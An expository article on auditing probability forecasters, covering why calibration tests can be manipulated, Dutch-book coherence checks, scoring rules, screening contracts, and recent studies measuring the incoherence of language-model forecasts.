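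The forecaster doesn't actually know the rainmaker's strategy, but it doesn't need to. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, applies when both players have finitely many strategies and may randomise. If a player has a good reply to each strategy the opponent might use, then a single randomised strategy guarantees an equally good result against all of them. In matching pennies, for example, a player who knew how likely the opponent was to show heads could win at least half the time, and a player who knows nothing can guarantee the same by tossing the coin. Here the good reply is to state the true chance of rain, so some randomised strategy keeps the expected error at or below 1/N against every rainmaker.

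Hart recalls that several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true". Hart's own proof shows only that a strategy for passing exists, whereas hedging procedures construct one.

For a single town such as Alder, Hart's bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 after 1,000 days and 0.05 after 8,000 days (about 22 years), whatever the weather. A sound forecaster with 1,000 independent forecasts in ten bins would show an error of only about 0.03 by chance, so an auditor might hope to catch the ignorant company by setting a strict limit.

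### Any finite test that a sound forecaster would pass

A stricter limit does not solve the problem. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) covers every test that ends after a fixed number of days and uses only the forecasts and the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes such a test at least 95% of the time, whatever process produces the weather. Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows only the rules of the test can then also pass about 95% of the time, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

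The argument is the same as Hart's, except that the forecaster wins by passing the test. The auditor designed the test so that a forecaster who knows the process can pass at least 95% of the time by stating its true probabilities. By the minimax theorem, this guarantee implies that a forecaster who knows nothing about the process has a single randomised strategy that passes at least 95% of the time, whatever the process is.

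The betting test from the last section has this weakness. It fails a sound forecaster at most 5% of the time, so over any fixed number of days, a company that knows nothing about floods has some strategy that lets it pass about 95% of the time. This assumes that the company knows the auditor's rule for choosing stakes, and that the auditor bets using only the forecasts and past outcomes.

Checking more patterns doesn't help much either. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats two dry days and two rainy days. A constant forecast of 50% matches the frequency of rain on odd days and on even days, but fails on days that follow two dry ones. An auditor could add that check and many others, but in 2003 Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any countable list of such checks, including every check a computer could carry out. The forecaster does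 have to learn the patterns on the list, such as rain after two dry days, so a company must become competent at reading past data to pass a long list.

Keeping the test secret may not stop such a forecaster. Foster and Vohra argue that a random choice among fair tests is itself a fair test, so the forecaster can treat a secret test as a single known one. This requires the forecaster to know how likely the auditor is to choose each test.

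A longer record does not help the auditor either. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the result to tests that may reject a forecaster at any time, with no fixed end date. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended it to tests that use an infinite record of daily forecasts and outcomes. Shmaya's theorem covers every test that is a Borel function, a technical condition that any test an auditor could write down would meet. The only exceptions are tests whose existence depends on the axiom of choice, and these have no practical use.

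These theorems guarantee that a winning strategy exists, but finding it may be hard. Fortnow and Vohra described a test in 2007 that takes a great deal of computation to manipulate. That should give an auditor some reassurance, since an ordinary company has limited computing power. The plain calibration test doesn't give the same reassurance, because the hedging procedure above needs only a column of tallies.

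### Scoring the forecaster instead

Foster and Hart conclude that auditors should test expertise with the Brier score, because nobody can guarantee a low one. If rain is a fair coin toss, for example, every forecaster's expected score is at least 0.25. But a test based on the score needs a pass mark, and Sandroni's theorem applies to that test too. A perfectly informed forecaster facing a fair coin scores 0.25, so the pass mark must be at least 0.25 for him to pass. Someone who knows nothing can then pass by always saying 50%, which scores exactly 0.25 on any sequence.

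The Brier score is more useful for comparing forecasters, because it rewards resolution, which is much harder to fake than calibration. Foster and Hart show how an outsider can add calibration to an expert's forecasts. Each day, the outsider replaces the expert's forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days when the expert gave the same forecast. If it rained on 40% of the days when the expert said 70%, the outsider says 40%. In the long run, the outsider's Brier score is better than the expert's by at least the expert's calibration term. The outsider needs no meteorology, but relies on the expert's ability to tell days apart.

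Switching to a different score doesn't expose a forecaster who games calibration. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that calibrated forecasts are also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule. They also show that such forecasts have some value. A customer who takes them at face value could not have done better on average by always responding to a given forecast differently, such as by treating every 30% as 50%. This holds for a customer who hears 50% every day in the alternating weather, although someone who saw the pattern would have done far better.

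### Asking for every forecast in advance

In the theorems, the company can make up its forecasts day by day. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) instead requires the forecaster to hand over a complete theory before any data arrive. A theory gives the probability of a flood after every possible history, including those that will never happen.

The auditor starts with a list of sequences that includes a close match for every possible future, such as all sequences with finitely many floods. Around each listed sequence, the auditor marks the other futures that begin the same way, with a shared beginning long enough that the company's own theory gives those futures a tiny probability. The auditor repeats this with ever smaller probabilities and rejects the theory if the actual future falls in a marked area every time. A correct theory gives that event probability zero, so an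 informed forecaster is certain to pass. If a company picks its theory at random, however, some futures fall in the marked areas of nearly all the theories it might pick, and on those futures it is certain to fail.

This test does not satisfy the prequential principle, which lets the auditor use only the forecasts actually issued. Olszewski and Sandroni say that their result, together with the theorems on daily forecasts, poses difficulties for the principle where forecasters may be strategic. They acknowledge that the futures on which an ignorant forecaster fails form a large set in a topological sense, which does not measure how likely those futures are. They also note that, for any finite list of possible processes, a forecaster can choose theories at random so that he will almost certainly pass under all of them. They do not claim that a theory that passes is close to the truth.

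The requirement is also hard to meet. A complete theory of daily floods in Alder for one year assigns a probability to each of about 10^110 possible histories. The flood company could supply it only as a program that computes any of these probabilities on request, and the program would have to include every input the company planned to use during the year.

### Assuming something about the weather

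Sandroni's theorem covers tests that must be fair under every possible process. If the auditor can rule out most processes, it becomes easier to tell an informed forecaster from an ignorant one. Suppose everyone agrees that Alder floods each day with the same unknown chance, independently of other days. An informed forecaster states that chance every day, and the auditor checks that the long-run frequency equals it. An ignorant forecaster has to guess the chance exactly to pass.

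In *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (2013), Sandroni and Shmaya study a wider class, exchangeable processes, in which the order of outcomes doesn't matter, so three floods in ten days are equally likely to fall on any three of them. De Finetti showed that such a process amounts to repeatedly tossing a coin whose bias was drawn at random. Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test for this class that an ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate, but it requires an infinite record. They prove that an ignorant forecaster can still pass when the record is finite, however long it is.

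Exchangeability describes floods poorly, because they cluster in storms and wet seasons. Where it does hold, distinguishing an informed forecaster from an ignorant one matters less, because the ignorant one can learn from past days. After k floods in n days, someone who started out knowing nothing can forecast (k + 1)/(n + 2), which converges on the informed forecast.

### Comparing forecasters

Customers often have several forecasts to choose from, and an auditor can test them together. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) describes one such test, cross-calibration, which Feinberg and Stewart proposed in 2008. The auditor groups the days by the combination of forecasts given, then compares each forecaster's probability with how often it rained in each group. In the alternating weather, one group contains the days when the first forecaster said 50% and the second said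 100%. It rained on all of those days, so the first forecaster fails and the second passes.

Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, whatever the other forecasters do. If such a forecaster is present, an ignorant one fails on all but a topologically small set of processes. As with the nonmanipulable test, that set might still contain the processes that matter.

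Another approach is to compare the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the actual outcomes. In the alternating weather, the cautious forecaster who says 10% and 90% gives each day's outcome a probability of 0.9, while the one who always says 50% gives it 0.5. The ratio is 1.8 a day and about 357 after ten days. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed in 2008 that, if one of two forecasters is informed, a test based on this ratio will probably either identify the informed one or find that the other's forecasts are close to his. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, turn the ratio into a rank between 0 and 1 and show that essentially no other ranking meets their three requirements for a fair and sensible ranking.

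However, ranking one forecaster above another doesn't show that either is right. In an example from Kavaler and Smorodinsky, the chance of rain is 50%, one forecaster always says 60%, and another always says 10%. A good comparison will favour the one who says 60%, even though both are wrong.

The main objection to comparing forecasters is that it can fail when all of them are uninformed. According to Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Olszewski and Sandroni proved in 2009 that two uninformed forecasters can independently pass a comparative test, even with an infinite record. Feinberg and Stewart have a variant of cross-calibration that several uninformed forecasters cannot all manipulate at once, but it sometimes fails an informed one. An auditor who insists on never failing an informed forecaster can therefore rely on comparison only if at least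 one of the forecasters is informed. For the flood company, that forecaster might be a national weather service. The company should then have to publish its forecasts no later than the service does, so that it cannot copy the service's.

### Contracts that only the informed accept

A customer can also offer terms that an ignorant company would refuse. Suppose the customer pays $1 for the forecasts and charges the company $5 if they fail a test that sound forecasts pass 95% of the time. An informed company expects to gain 75 cents. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that if the test is manipulable, an ignorant company can expect the same gain and will sign. If the test is nonmanipulable, an ignorant company would lose $4 in the worst case, so it will refuse if it judges contracts by their worst case, though a less cautious company might still sign.

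Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that pays each forecaster the difference between its rival's Brier score and its own, plus a small bonus. Suppose a company thinks the chance of a flood is either 20% or 60% and has no idea which. Its safest forecast is 40%, and if the rival knows the true chance, the company's expected score is 0.04 worse than the rival's. With a bonus of 0.03, the company expects to lose 0.01 in the worst case, so it refuses the contract. An informed company expects at least the bonus, whatever the rival does. But the customer must know which forecasts the company finds plausible in order to set the bonus, and two ignorant companies that give identical forecasts both collect it.

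In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) treat expertise as the ability to gather information. They prove that if experts cannot do this, every charlatan would also accept any contract that every expert would accept. If experts can gather information, a simple contract separates them from charlatans. The forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome he thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens.

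Suppose that Alder has a 75% chance of flooding this winter under one model of the river and a 25% chance under another. A survey costing $1 points to the right model three times in four. A contract pays the forecaster $7.50 to name an outcome, flood or no flood, and charges him $16 if that outcome occurs. An expert who commissions the survey names the outcome that it makes less likely. He pays the penalty with probability 3/8, so he expects to gain 50 cents. A charlatan who thinks the two models equally likely expects to pay the penalty half the time and lose 50 cents on average. But a charlatan who believes that one of the outcomes has less than about a 47% chance will accept the contract and name that outcome. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter all charlatans.

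### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

Even a well-informed forecaster may do better by lying if the auditor scores calibration alone. Suppose he faces 100 days with exactly a 50% chance of rain, followed by 100 days whose weather he knows for certain. If it rains on 54 of the first 100 days, his honest forecasts will have a calibration error of 0.02. If he also says 50% on eight later days that he knows will be dry, it will have rained on 54 of the 108 days with a 50% forecast, and his calibration error will be zero. The false forecasts also reduce the smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration from positive values to zero. They worsen the Brier score, because each one adds 0.25 to the total, and together they raise the average over the 200 days by 0.01.

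Vague forecasts can also lower measured calibration error when the forecaster makes them all before seeing any outcome. A perfectly informed forecaster with 200 forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1 has an expected ten-bin calibration error of about 0.07. If he says 50% every time instead, all the forecasts share one bin, chance variation largely cancels, and the expected error falls to about 0.02. But his expected Brier score worsens from 0.17 to 0.25.

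A measure is truthful if a forecaster minimises its expected value by stating the true probabilities. In 2024 Haghtalab and colleagues examined the existing calibration measures and found that none was close to truthful. They proposed calculating smooth calibration error on a random sample of the days, including each day with probability one half. The forecaster can make the whole record balance, but he cannot know which days the auditor will draw. In the example with the eight false forecasts, the gap in the sample averages about 2.1 rainy days, compared with about 2.6 if he forecasts honestly. Lying still helps a little, but Haghtalab and colleagues prove that its advantage never exceeds a constant factor. In 2025 Qiao and Zhao designed a measure of the same type that also limits how much customers can lose by acting on the forecasts.

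In 2025, Hartline, Hu and Wu proposed a measure that is exactly truthful when the forecaster makes all the forecasts at once and the outcomes are independent. The auditor splits the forecasts at a threshold, adds up the gaps between outcomes and forecasts on each side, squares the two totals, adds the squares and averages this sum over all thresholds. Squaring removes the reward for vagueness because chance adds the same expected amount to the sum however the forecaster sorts the days. The measure does not prevent the trick with the eight dry days, which relies on seeing early outcomes before making later forecasts. Its guarantee would also fail for 50 towns that tend to flood together, because their outcomes are not independent.

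### What a pass and a failure show

Gaming the test makes failures rarer, but a failure still counts against a company whatever its motives. If a sound forecaster fails at most 5% of the time, an auditor who rejects every failing company's claim will still wrongly reject a sound forecaster at most 5% of the time.

The value of a pass depends on how many companies would game the test. Suppose that 40% of forecasting companies are sound and pass 95% of the time, and that the others have honest faults that the auditor catches 80% of the time. A company that passes then has a 76% chance of being sound. If half of the unsound companies game the test and also pass 95% of the time, the chance is 52%. If they all do, it is 40%, the same as before the audit, so the customer has learned nothing about whether the company understands floods. The pass still shows that the stated probabilities matched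 the past frequencies the auditor checked.

The auditor can learn more from a pass by using information that the company lacks. Sandroni's theorem does not guarantee that a company that knows nothing can pass when the auditor bets using private snowfall readings, because the company cannot prepare for patterns in data it never sees. The auditor can also compare the company's probabilities with those of the best public forecast. If that forecast gives the right probabilities for anyone with public information, a company that knows no more than the public has at most a 5% chance of ever giving the actual outcomes 20 times the probability that the public forecast gave them. This follows from the same inequality that protects sound forecasters in the betting test. Copying the public forecast keeps the ratio at 1. A company that reaches 20 probably knows something the public doesn't, unless the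 public forecast was poor.

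## Coherence: whether the probabilities fit together

Every test so far requires waiting for outcomes, but an auditor can check immediately whether the published probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose the flood company publishes a 30% chance that Alder floods tomorrow, a 25% chance that Birch does, and a 60% chance that at least one of them does. Like the earlier impossible figure for the two towns, the 60% allows a Dutch book. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 when the event happens, a bettor can buy the Alder and Birch tickets for 55 cents in total and sell an "Alder or Birch" ticket for 60 cents. The bettor gains five cents if neither town or only one floods, and $1.05 if both do.

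### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem showing that, for any finite list of events, a bettor can find a Dutch book against the stated probabilities exactly when no single probability distribution is consistent with all of them.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose the numbers come from one distribution. Under that distribution, a ticket priced at 30 cents pays 30 cents on average, so buying or selling it has an expected profit of zero. Any combination of tickets then also has an expected profit of zero, so it can't make a profit in every outcome. A bettor who finds a guaranteed profit has therefore proved that the numbers are incoherent.

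To test a longer list, the auditor writes down every combination of outcomes that logic allows (four in the case of Alder and Birch) and looks for the best set of bets:

largest guaranteed profit = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i) ], with Σ |b_i| ≤ 1.

Here p_i is the stated probability of event i, b_i is the stake on it (negative for a ticket sold), and M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. Total stakes are limited because doubling every bet would otherwise double the profit. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly when the list of outcomes is short. For the three flood tickets, the best plan stakes a third of a dollar on each and guarantees 1.7 cents.

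The same figure measures how far the numbers are from being coherent. The nearest coherent set is 31.7% for Alder, 26.7% for Birch and 58.3% for either, each 1.7 points from the published number. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, prove that this distance always equals the profit per dollar staked that a bettor can guarantee, using the minimax theorem that Hart used for calibration. If the bettor knew the true chance of every outcome, the best bet would be on the event whose price was furthest from its true probability, and the expected profit per dollar staked would be that gap. This profit is smallest when the weather follows the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible. By the minimax theorem, the bettor can guarantee that much without knowing the true chances. If no distribution matches the prices, the smallest possible gap is above zero,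 so the bettor can guarantee a profit, which proves the other half of de Finetti's theorem.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that if the largest guaranteed profit is zero, no other test of the same numbers can show them to be incoherent. The coherence of a published list is therefore among the few claims that an outsider can fully verify.

Long lists are hard to check because each extra town doubles the number of possible outcomes, and 50 towns have about 10^15. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking a whole list is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large list. Checking small groups of questions is easy but can miss a contradiction. Suppose the company gives Alder, Birch and a third town, Cedar, a 50% chance each, and gives every pair a 90% chance that exactly one of the two floods. The three numbers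 for any one pair are coherent. But on any day at least two of the three towns must both flood or both stay dry, so at most two of the pairs can differ. The three pair probabilities therefore can't add up to more than 200%, and the company's add up to 270%.

### What incoherence costs

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, show that incoherence makes forecasts worse even if nobody bets on them. Under any continuous proper scoring rule, with scores added up over all the events, a set of forecasts is incoherent exactly when some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome. The table compares the company's numbers with the nearest coherent set, using the Brier score summed over the three forecasts.

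| What happens | Published: 30%, 25%, 60% | Repaired: 31.7%, 26.7%, 58.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither town floods | 0.5125 | 0.5117 |
| Only Alder floods | 0.7125 | 0.7117 |
| Only Birch floods | 0.8125 | 0.8117 |
| Both flood | 1.2125 | 1.1783 |

The reason is geometric. Three forecasts can be plotted as a point in space, and so can each possible outcome: (0, 0, 0) if neither town floods, (1, 0, 1) if only Alder does, and so on. The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these outcome points, and they fill a solid with flat faces. The summed Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. Moving a point from outside the solid to the nearest point on its surface brings it closer to everything in the solid, including every outcome. Predd and colleagues prove the same for other scoring rules, using a more general notion of distance. In *Necessary and Sufficient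 Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) reports that later work extended the result to scores that are not sums over separate events, and also weakens the continuity requirement.

The guaranteed gain is small, though. For the Brier score, it is at least the squared distance between the two sets of forecasts, which here totals 0.0008 across the three forecasts. A contradiction of five percentage points barely reduces the company's accuracy unless both towns flood. The contradiction is stronger evidence of a problem in how the company produces its numbers than of large errors in the numbers themselves.

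The theorem also doesn't identify which number is wrong. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a forecaster who says that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest coherent pair is 45% and 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this repair changes the first forecast, which was exactly right. This doesn't contradict Predd and colleagues, because their guarantee covers only the total score. The repair worsens the first forecast's expected score by 0.0025 and improves the second's by 0.0175.

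### The bettor who never comes

One objection is that nobody trades tickets at the company's prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several forms of it. An incoherent forecaster may never meet a clever bettor, and can refuse to bet with one. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that incoherent prices also offer a sure gain to a forecaster who takes the other side of the same bets. On this view, being open to a sure loss doesn't show that a forecaster has done anything wrong.

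A common reply, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms attributes to Frank Ramsey, who anticipated the theorem, is that the bet only illustrates an inconsistency that exists without it. An Alder ticket and a Birch ticket together always pay at least as much as one "Alder or Birch" ticket, yet by the company's numbers the pair is worth less. Critics answer that the values of bets don't always add up. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both.

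That answer matters for a theory of rational belief but much less for an audit, because the customers are the ones who use the numbers. An insurer whose policy pays $1 million if either town floods expects to pay $600,000 according to the combined forecast, and at most $550,000 according to the separate ones. It has to choose between them without any reason from the company to prefer either. The scoring argument also doesn't require a bettor. The audit can't establish that the company is irrational, however. The encyclopedia describes a person who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved and so is less than certain of it. That person is incoherent but not unreasonable, and a forecaster can similarly fail to notice that two questions are connected.

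### Dutch books against language models

Andrews and Sarkar applied the linear program to 15 language models, using 365,100 requests. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, they gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. The four ranges, divided at zero and at one standard deviation either side, give 14 possible questions when taken singly or in combination. They asked each question in a fresh session, as if it came from a different customer.

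The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Because profit equals distance, 0.199 means that at least one of the 14 probabilities would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than newer and larger systems such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but a bettor could still have made a guaranteed profit of at least 0.001 per dollar on 48 of the 100 stock-days. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% to the return falling in either.

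Accuracy varied much less than coherence. The models' average Brier scores lay between 0.197 and 0.216, and of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. The two rankings still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean the same order). That correlation comes from 15 models on one kind of question, and memorization may have raised it. Several of the models have training data that runs past the sample dates, and a model that had memorized what the stocks did would look both accurate and coherent.

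Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions put to GPT-OSS-120B. These changes show how easily coherence moves:

- Notes that should make no difference raised the guaranteed profit, in the worst cases about tenfold. Among them were a remark that the requester felt optimistic and a remark that the requester's phone battery was at 70%.
- Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit. Telling the model to count those frequencies itself raised it, and so did adding a news headline.
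- Asking about an event and its opposite together lowered the profit. Asking all 14 questions in one request brought it almost to zero.
- Adding questions about two stocks at once raised the profit by 0.0024. Questions spanning several days also raised it.

Adding questions can never lower the incoherence measure, because the bettor has more bets to choose from. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight questions each, and the sets with tighter logical links were still more incoherent, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

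Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also found an effect of asking everything together, in a different setting. They built 30 groups of related events from ForecastBench questions about politics, economics and technology. When they put the questions to three models in separate chats, most combinations of model and probability rule produced violations more than half the time. Within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4. With only ten groups for each rule, the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop is large. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a shared memory between chats.

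Dragonevskiy gives another reason separate requests disagree. Suppose half the writers of a model's training text assert a claim and half deny it, and each camp tends to write in its own style. A model that predicts text perfectly should give the claim a higher probability when the question is written in the believers' style. If it gives 60% in one style and 40% in the other, a bettor who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 makes 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More training data of the same kind would not remove the disagreement, because the model is already predicting that data correctly.

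### Consistency and later accuracy

If coherent forecasters were also accurate, a customer could judge forecasts for 2050 today by checking their coherence. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) looked for such a link in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten logical relations. Three involve conditional forecasts, where the chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The table shows the other seven for a company that gives Alder a 30% chance and Birch 25%.

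| Relation | Requirement | In the flood example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite sum to 100% | "No flood in Alder" must be 70% |
| Paraphrase | The same event in other words has the same probability | "The Alder gauge passes its mark" must be 30% |
| Consequence | An event is no likelier than anything it implies | "Alder floods by over a metre" is at most 30% |
| And | Limits on both events happening | Between 0% and 25% |
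| Or | Limits on at least one happening | Between 30% and 55% |
| And with or | The two separate chances sum to the same total as "and" plus "or" | "And" plus "or" must be 55% |
| But | "Or" equals one event plus the other happening without it | "Or" must be 30% plus "Birch but not Alder" |

Paleka and colleagues scored violations in two ways. The first score is the profit a trader could guarantee against an automated market that quotes the forecasts as prices and pays out by a logarithmic rule. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores about 0.01, while 50% and 51% scores about 0.0001. Errors of the same size score higher near certainty, so 89% and 1%, which also miss the required total of 100% by ten points, score about 0.06. The second score is the number of standard deviations between the forecasts and those of an imaginary forecaster who simulates the future many times and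 reports how often each event occurs. Under either method, a forecaster fails if it scores at least as badly as 50% and 60% would.

The researchers generated groups of related questions from forecasting sites and news articles, and asked forecasters built on eight language models about each question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs of a question and its negation. The researchers also compared the violations with the forecasters' Brier scores on resolved questions. Across forecasters, the correlation between total violations and Brier scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the source and the scoring method. Checks with conditional forecasts had the highest correlations, one reaching 0.92. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on questions from forecasting sites and −0.36 on questions from the news, where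 less consistent forecasters were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy to better models being better at both. Customers could still use consistency to rank models, but it stops being a guide to accuracy when a company works on consistency itself. The researchers tested this by building a forecaster that asks a language model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. It became more consistent on the relations they had adjusted for, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other relations. Even a forecaster that gives 50% for every question would pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly.

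### Making forecasts consistent

Recent work shows that a company can easily make its probabilities coherent, but that doing so may add little accuracy. Kotawala (2026) plots probabilities of 39%, 73%, 67% and 71% for four outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so they add up to 250% instead of 100%. Kotawala tried three natural remedies, and each failed or made matters worse: letting the model look things up, telling it that the outcomes exclude one another, and having another model combine the answers.

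Yuan and colleagues had more success with a model that reads the reasoning behind each forecast. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write related questions for every ForecastBench question, covering the opposite event, a full set of alternatives, and a chain of events each implying the next. A version of GPT-5.1 with web search then forecast each question separately and gave its reasons. They trained a smaller model to read each group of forecasts and reasons and produce new probabilities, penalizing it for inaccuracy and contradictions. On 1,587 later questions, this lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares this method with other ways of adjusting the same forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements.

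| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions among alternatives | Change in contradictions along chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the reasons. When Yuan and colleagues withheld them, the improvement shrank to 2.7%, about what simple projection onto the nearest coherent set achieves. The last row matters most to an auditor, because those forecasts were perfectly consistent but less accurate than the contradictory ones they replaced.

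Dragonevskiy instead trained small language models against an opponent that searches for Dutch books. This cut the profit from questions about an event and its opposite by a factor of about 100, but half of the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration prevented the collapse. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent, but it was also almost certain of its answers to most questions. A forecaster that gives every event either 0% or 100% is coherent as long as those probabilities don't conflict, even if it is often wrong. Conversely, Matta, Naphade and Zou found in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that common ways of extracting a language model's confidence break the rules of coherence even when the results look well calibrated.

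### Rounding, noise and mismatched questions

Before accusing a company, an auditor has to rule out three innocent explanations, of which rounding is the easiest to check. Rounding to whole percentages moves each number by at most half a point, so a coherent set can be at most 0.005 from coherence after rounding. The flood company's three numbers are 0.017 away, more than three times that limit. If the company rounds to the nearest 5%, however, the limit is 0.025, and rounding could explain the gap. Andrews and Sarkar had the models answer to four decimal places, so rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005.

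Sampling noise is harder to exclude. Suppose the company simulates tomorrow's weather 1,000 times for each question and reports how often the event happened. If it reuses the same 1,000 simulations for every question, its numbers will be coherent. If it runs new ones each time, each answer has its own chance error, and the gap between the combined figure and the sum of its parts has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If Alder and Birch never flooded together, a gap of five points would then turn up by chance on about one morning in forty. An auditor who checks forty combinations every morning should expect to find about one such gap a day.

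Noisy numbers are still incoherent as published, and the insurer still has two prices for one risk, but the remedy is more simulations rather than a better model. An auditor with query access can distinguish noise from systematic contradiction by repeating each question and averaging the answers, which reduces only the noise. Andrews and Sarkar did this with GPT-OSS-120B. About 95% of its answers were identical in all five attempts, and averaging reduced the guaranteed profit only modestly, so noise explains little of that model's incoherence.

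The third explanation is that the questions don't quite match. If the town forecasts cover midnight to midnight and the combined forecast covers the 24 hours from six in the morning, then 30%, 25% and 60% need not conflict. Similarly, "Will the home team win?" and "Will the home team lose?" are not opposites if the game can end in a draw. Stock returns are convenient for testing because arithmetic alone determines how the ranges relate. For questions in ordinary language, Paleka and colleagues used a language model to discard groups whose detailed definitions did not match the intended relation. Yuan and colleagues did the same, and their checker rejected 35 of 404 sets of alternatives. They then read 50 approved groups of each type themselves and found no errors, which puts the error rate below about 6% for each type with 95% confidence. That is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds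 of groups, but an auditor who accuses a company over a single contradiction should read the definitions in full.

### Too few related questions

In all of these studies the researchers chose the questions, which the flood company's subscribers can't do. The company's 50 daily town forecasts can't contradict one another, because any 50 numbers between 0 and 1 could come from a distribution in which the towns flood independently. The early forecasts for later days add no further check, since a flood on Tuesday neither implies nor rules out a flood on Wednesday.

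An outsider can check coherence only for combinations of towns, and the check may not reveal much. The company publishes probabilities for only a few of the 1,225 pairs. With Alder at 30% and Birch at 25%, any figure from 30% to 55% for "Alder or Birch" is coherent, so even a badly wrong figure will often pass. The test would be exact if the company also published the probability that both towns flood. If that were 15%, the figure for at least one flooding would have to be 40%.

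A company that expects an audit can make sure it passes by no longer publishing combined forecasts, or by calculating them from the separate ones. Treating the towns as independent gives "Alder or Birch" a 47.5% chance. The three probabilities are then coherent, but 47.5% is too high because the two towns share a river and tend to flood together.

With query access, the auditor can write the missing questions, as Yuan and colleagues did, and ask as many as the linear program needs. The auditor should send them in separate sessions, as customers do, and mix them with ordinary questions. Otherwise, a system that gives contradictory answers to different customers can process the whole list together and give the auditor consistent answers.

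## What can be shown about calibration before any outcome is known

An auditor with query access can ask the flood company for the chance that Alder floods tomorrow and, in a separate session, for the chance that it stays dry. Suppose the company answers 80% to both every day. These answers are incoherent, and they show a calibration error even before anyone knows whether Alder flooded. If Alder floods on a share f of days, the flood answers are off by |0.8 − f| and the dry answers by |0.8 − (1 − f)|. These errors add up to at least 0.6 whatever f is, so their average is at least 0.3.

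Two companies can contradict each other in the same way. If one always gives Alder a 90% chance of flooding and another always gives it 20%, they cannot both be calibrated, and at least one must be off by 35 points or more. An outsider can therefore refute a claim of calibration from the probabilities alone, but can't verify one, because any set of probabilities would be miscalibrated under some pattern of outcomes.

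### Two forecasters who cannot both be calibrated

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, call two forecasters mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both of them calibrated. Forecasters who disagree can still be mutually calibrated. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% and one who sees the pattern disagree every day, yet both are calibrated.

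Suppose instead that the flood company gives Alder 10% on half of all days and 70% on the other half, while the national weather service always says 50%. Alder floods on 40% of days if the company is calibrated and on 50% if the service is. Every day, a trader could buy a flood ticket from the company at its stated price and sell one to the service for 50 cents. The trader would gain 40 cents on each 10% day and lose 20 cents on each 70% day, for an average profit of 10 cents a day whether or not Alder ever floods.

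Two forecasters can have the same average forecast and still not both be calibrated. Suppose the company gives a 10% chance of flooding whenever the service gives 90%, and 90% whenever the service gives 10%. If the two cases are equally common, both forecasters average 50%. But at least one is miscalibrated, because floods can't follow the same days both 10% and 90% of the time.

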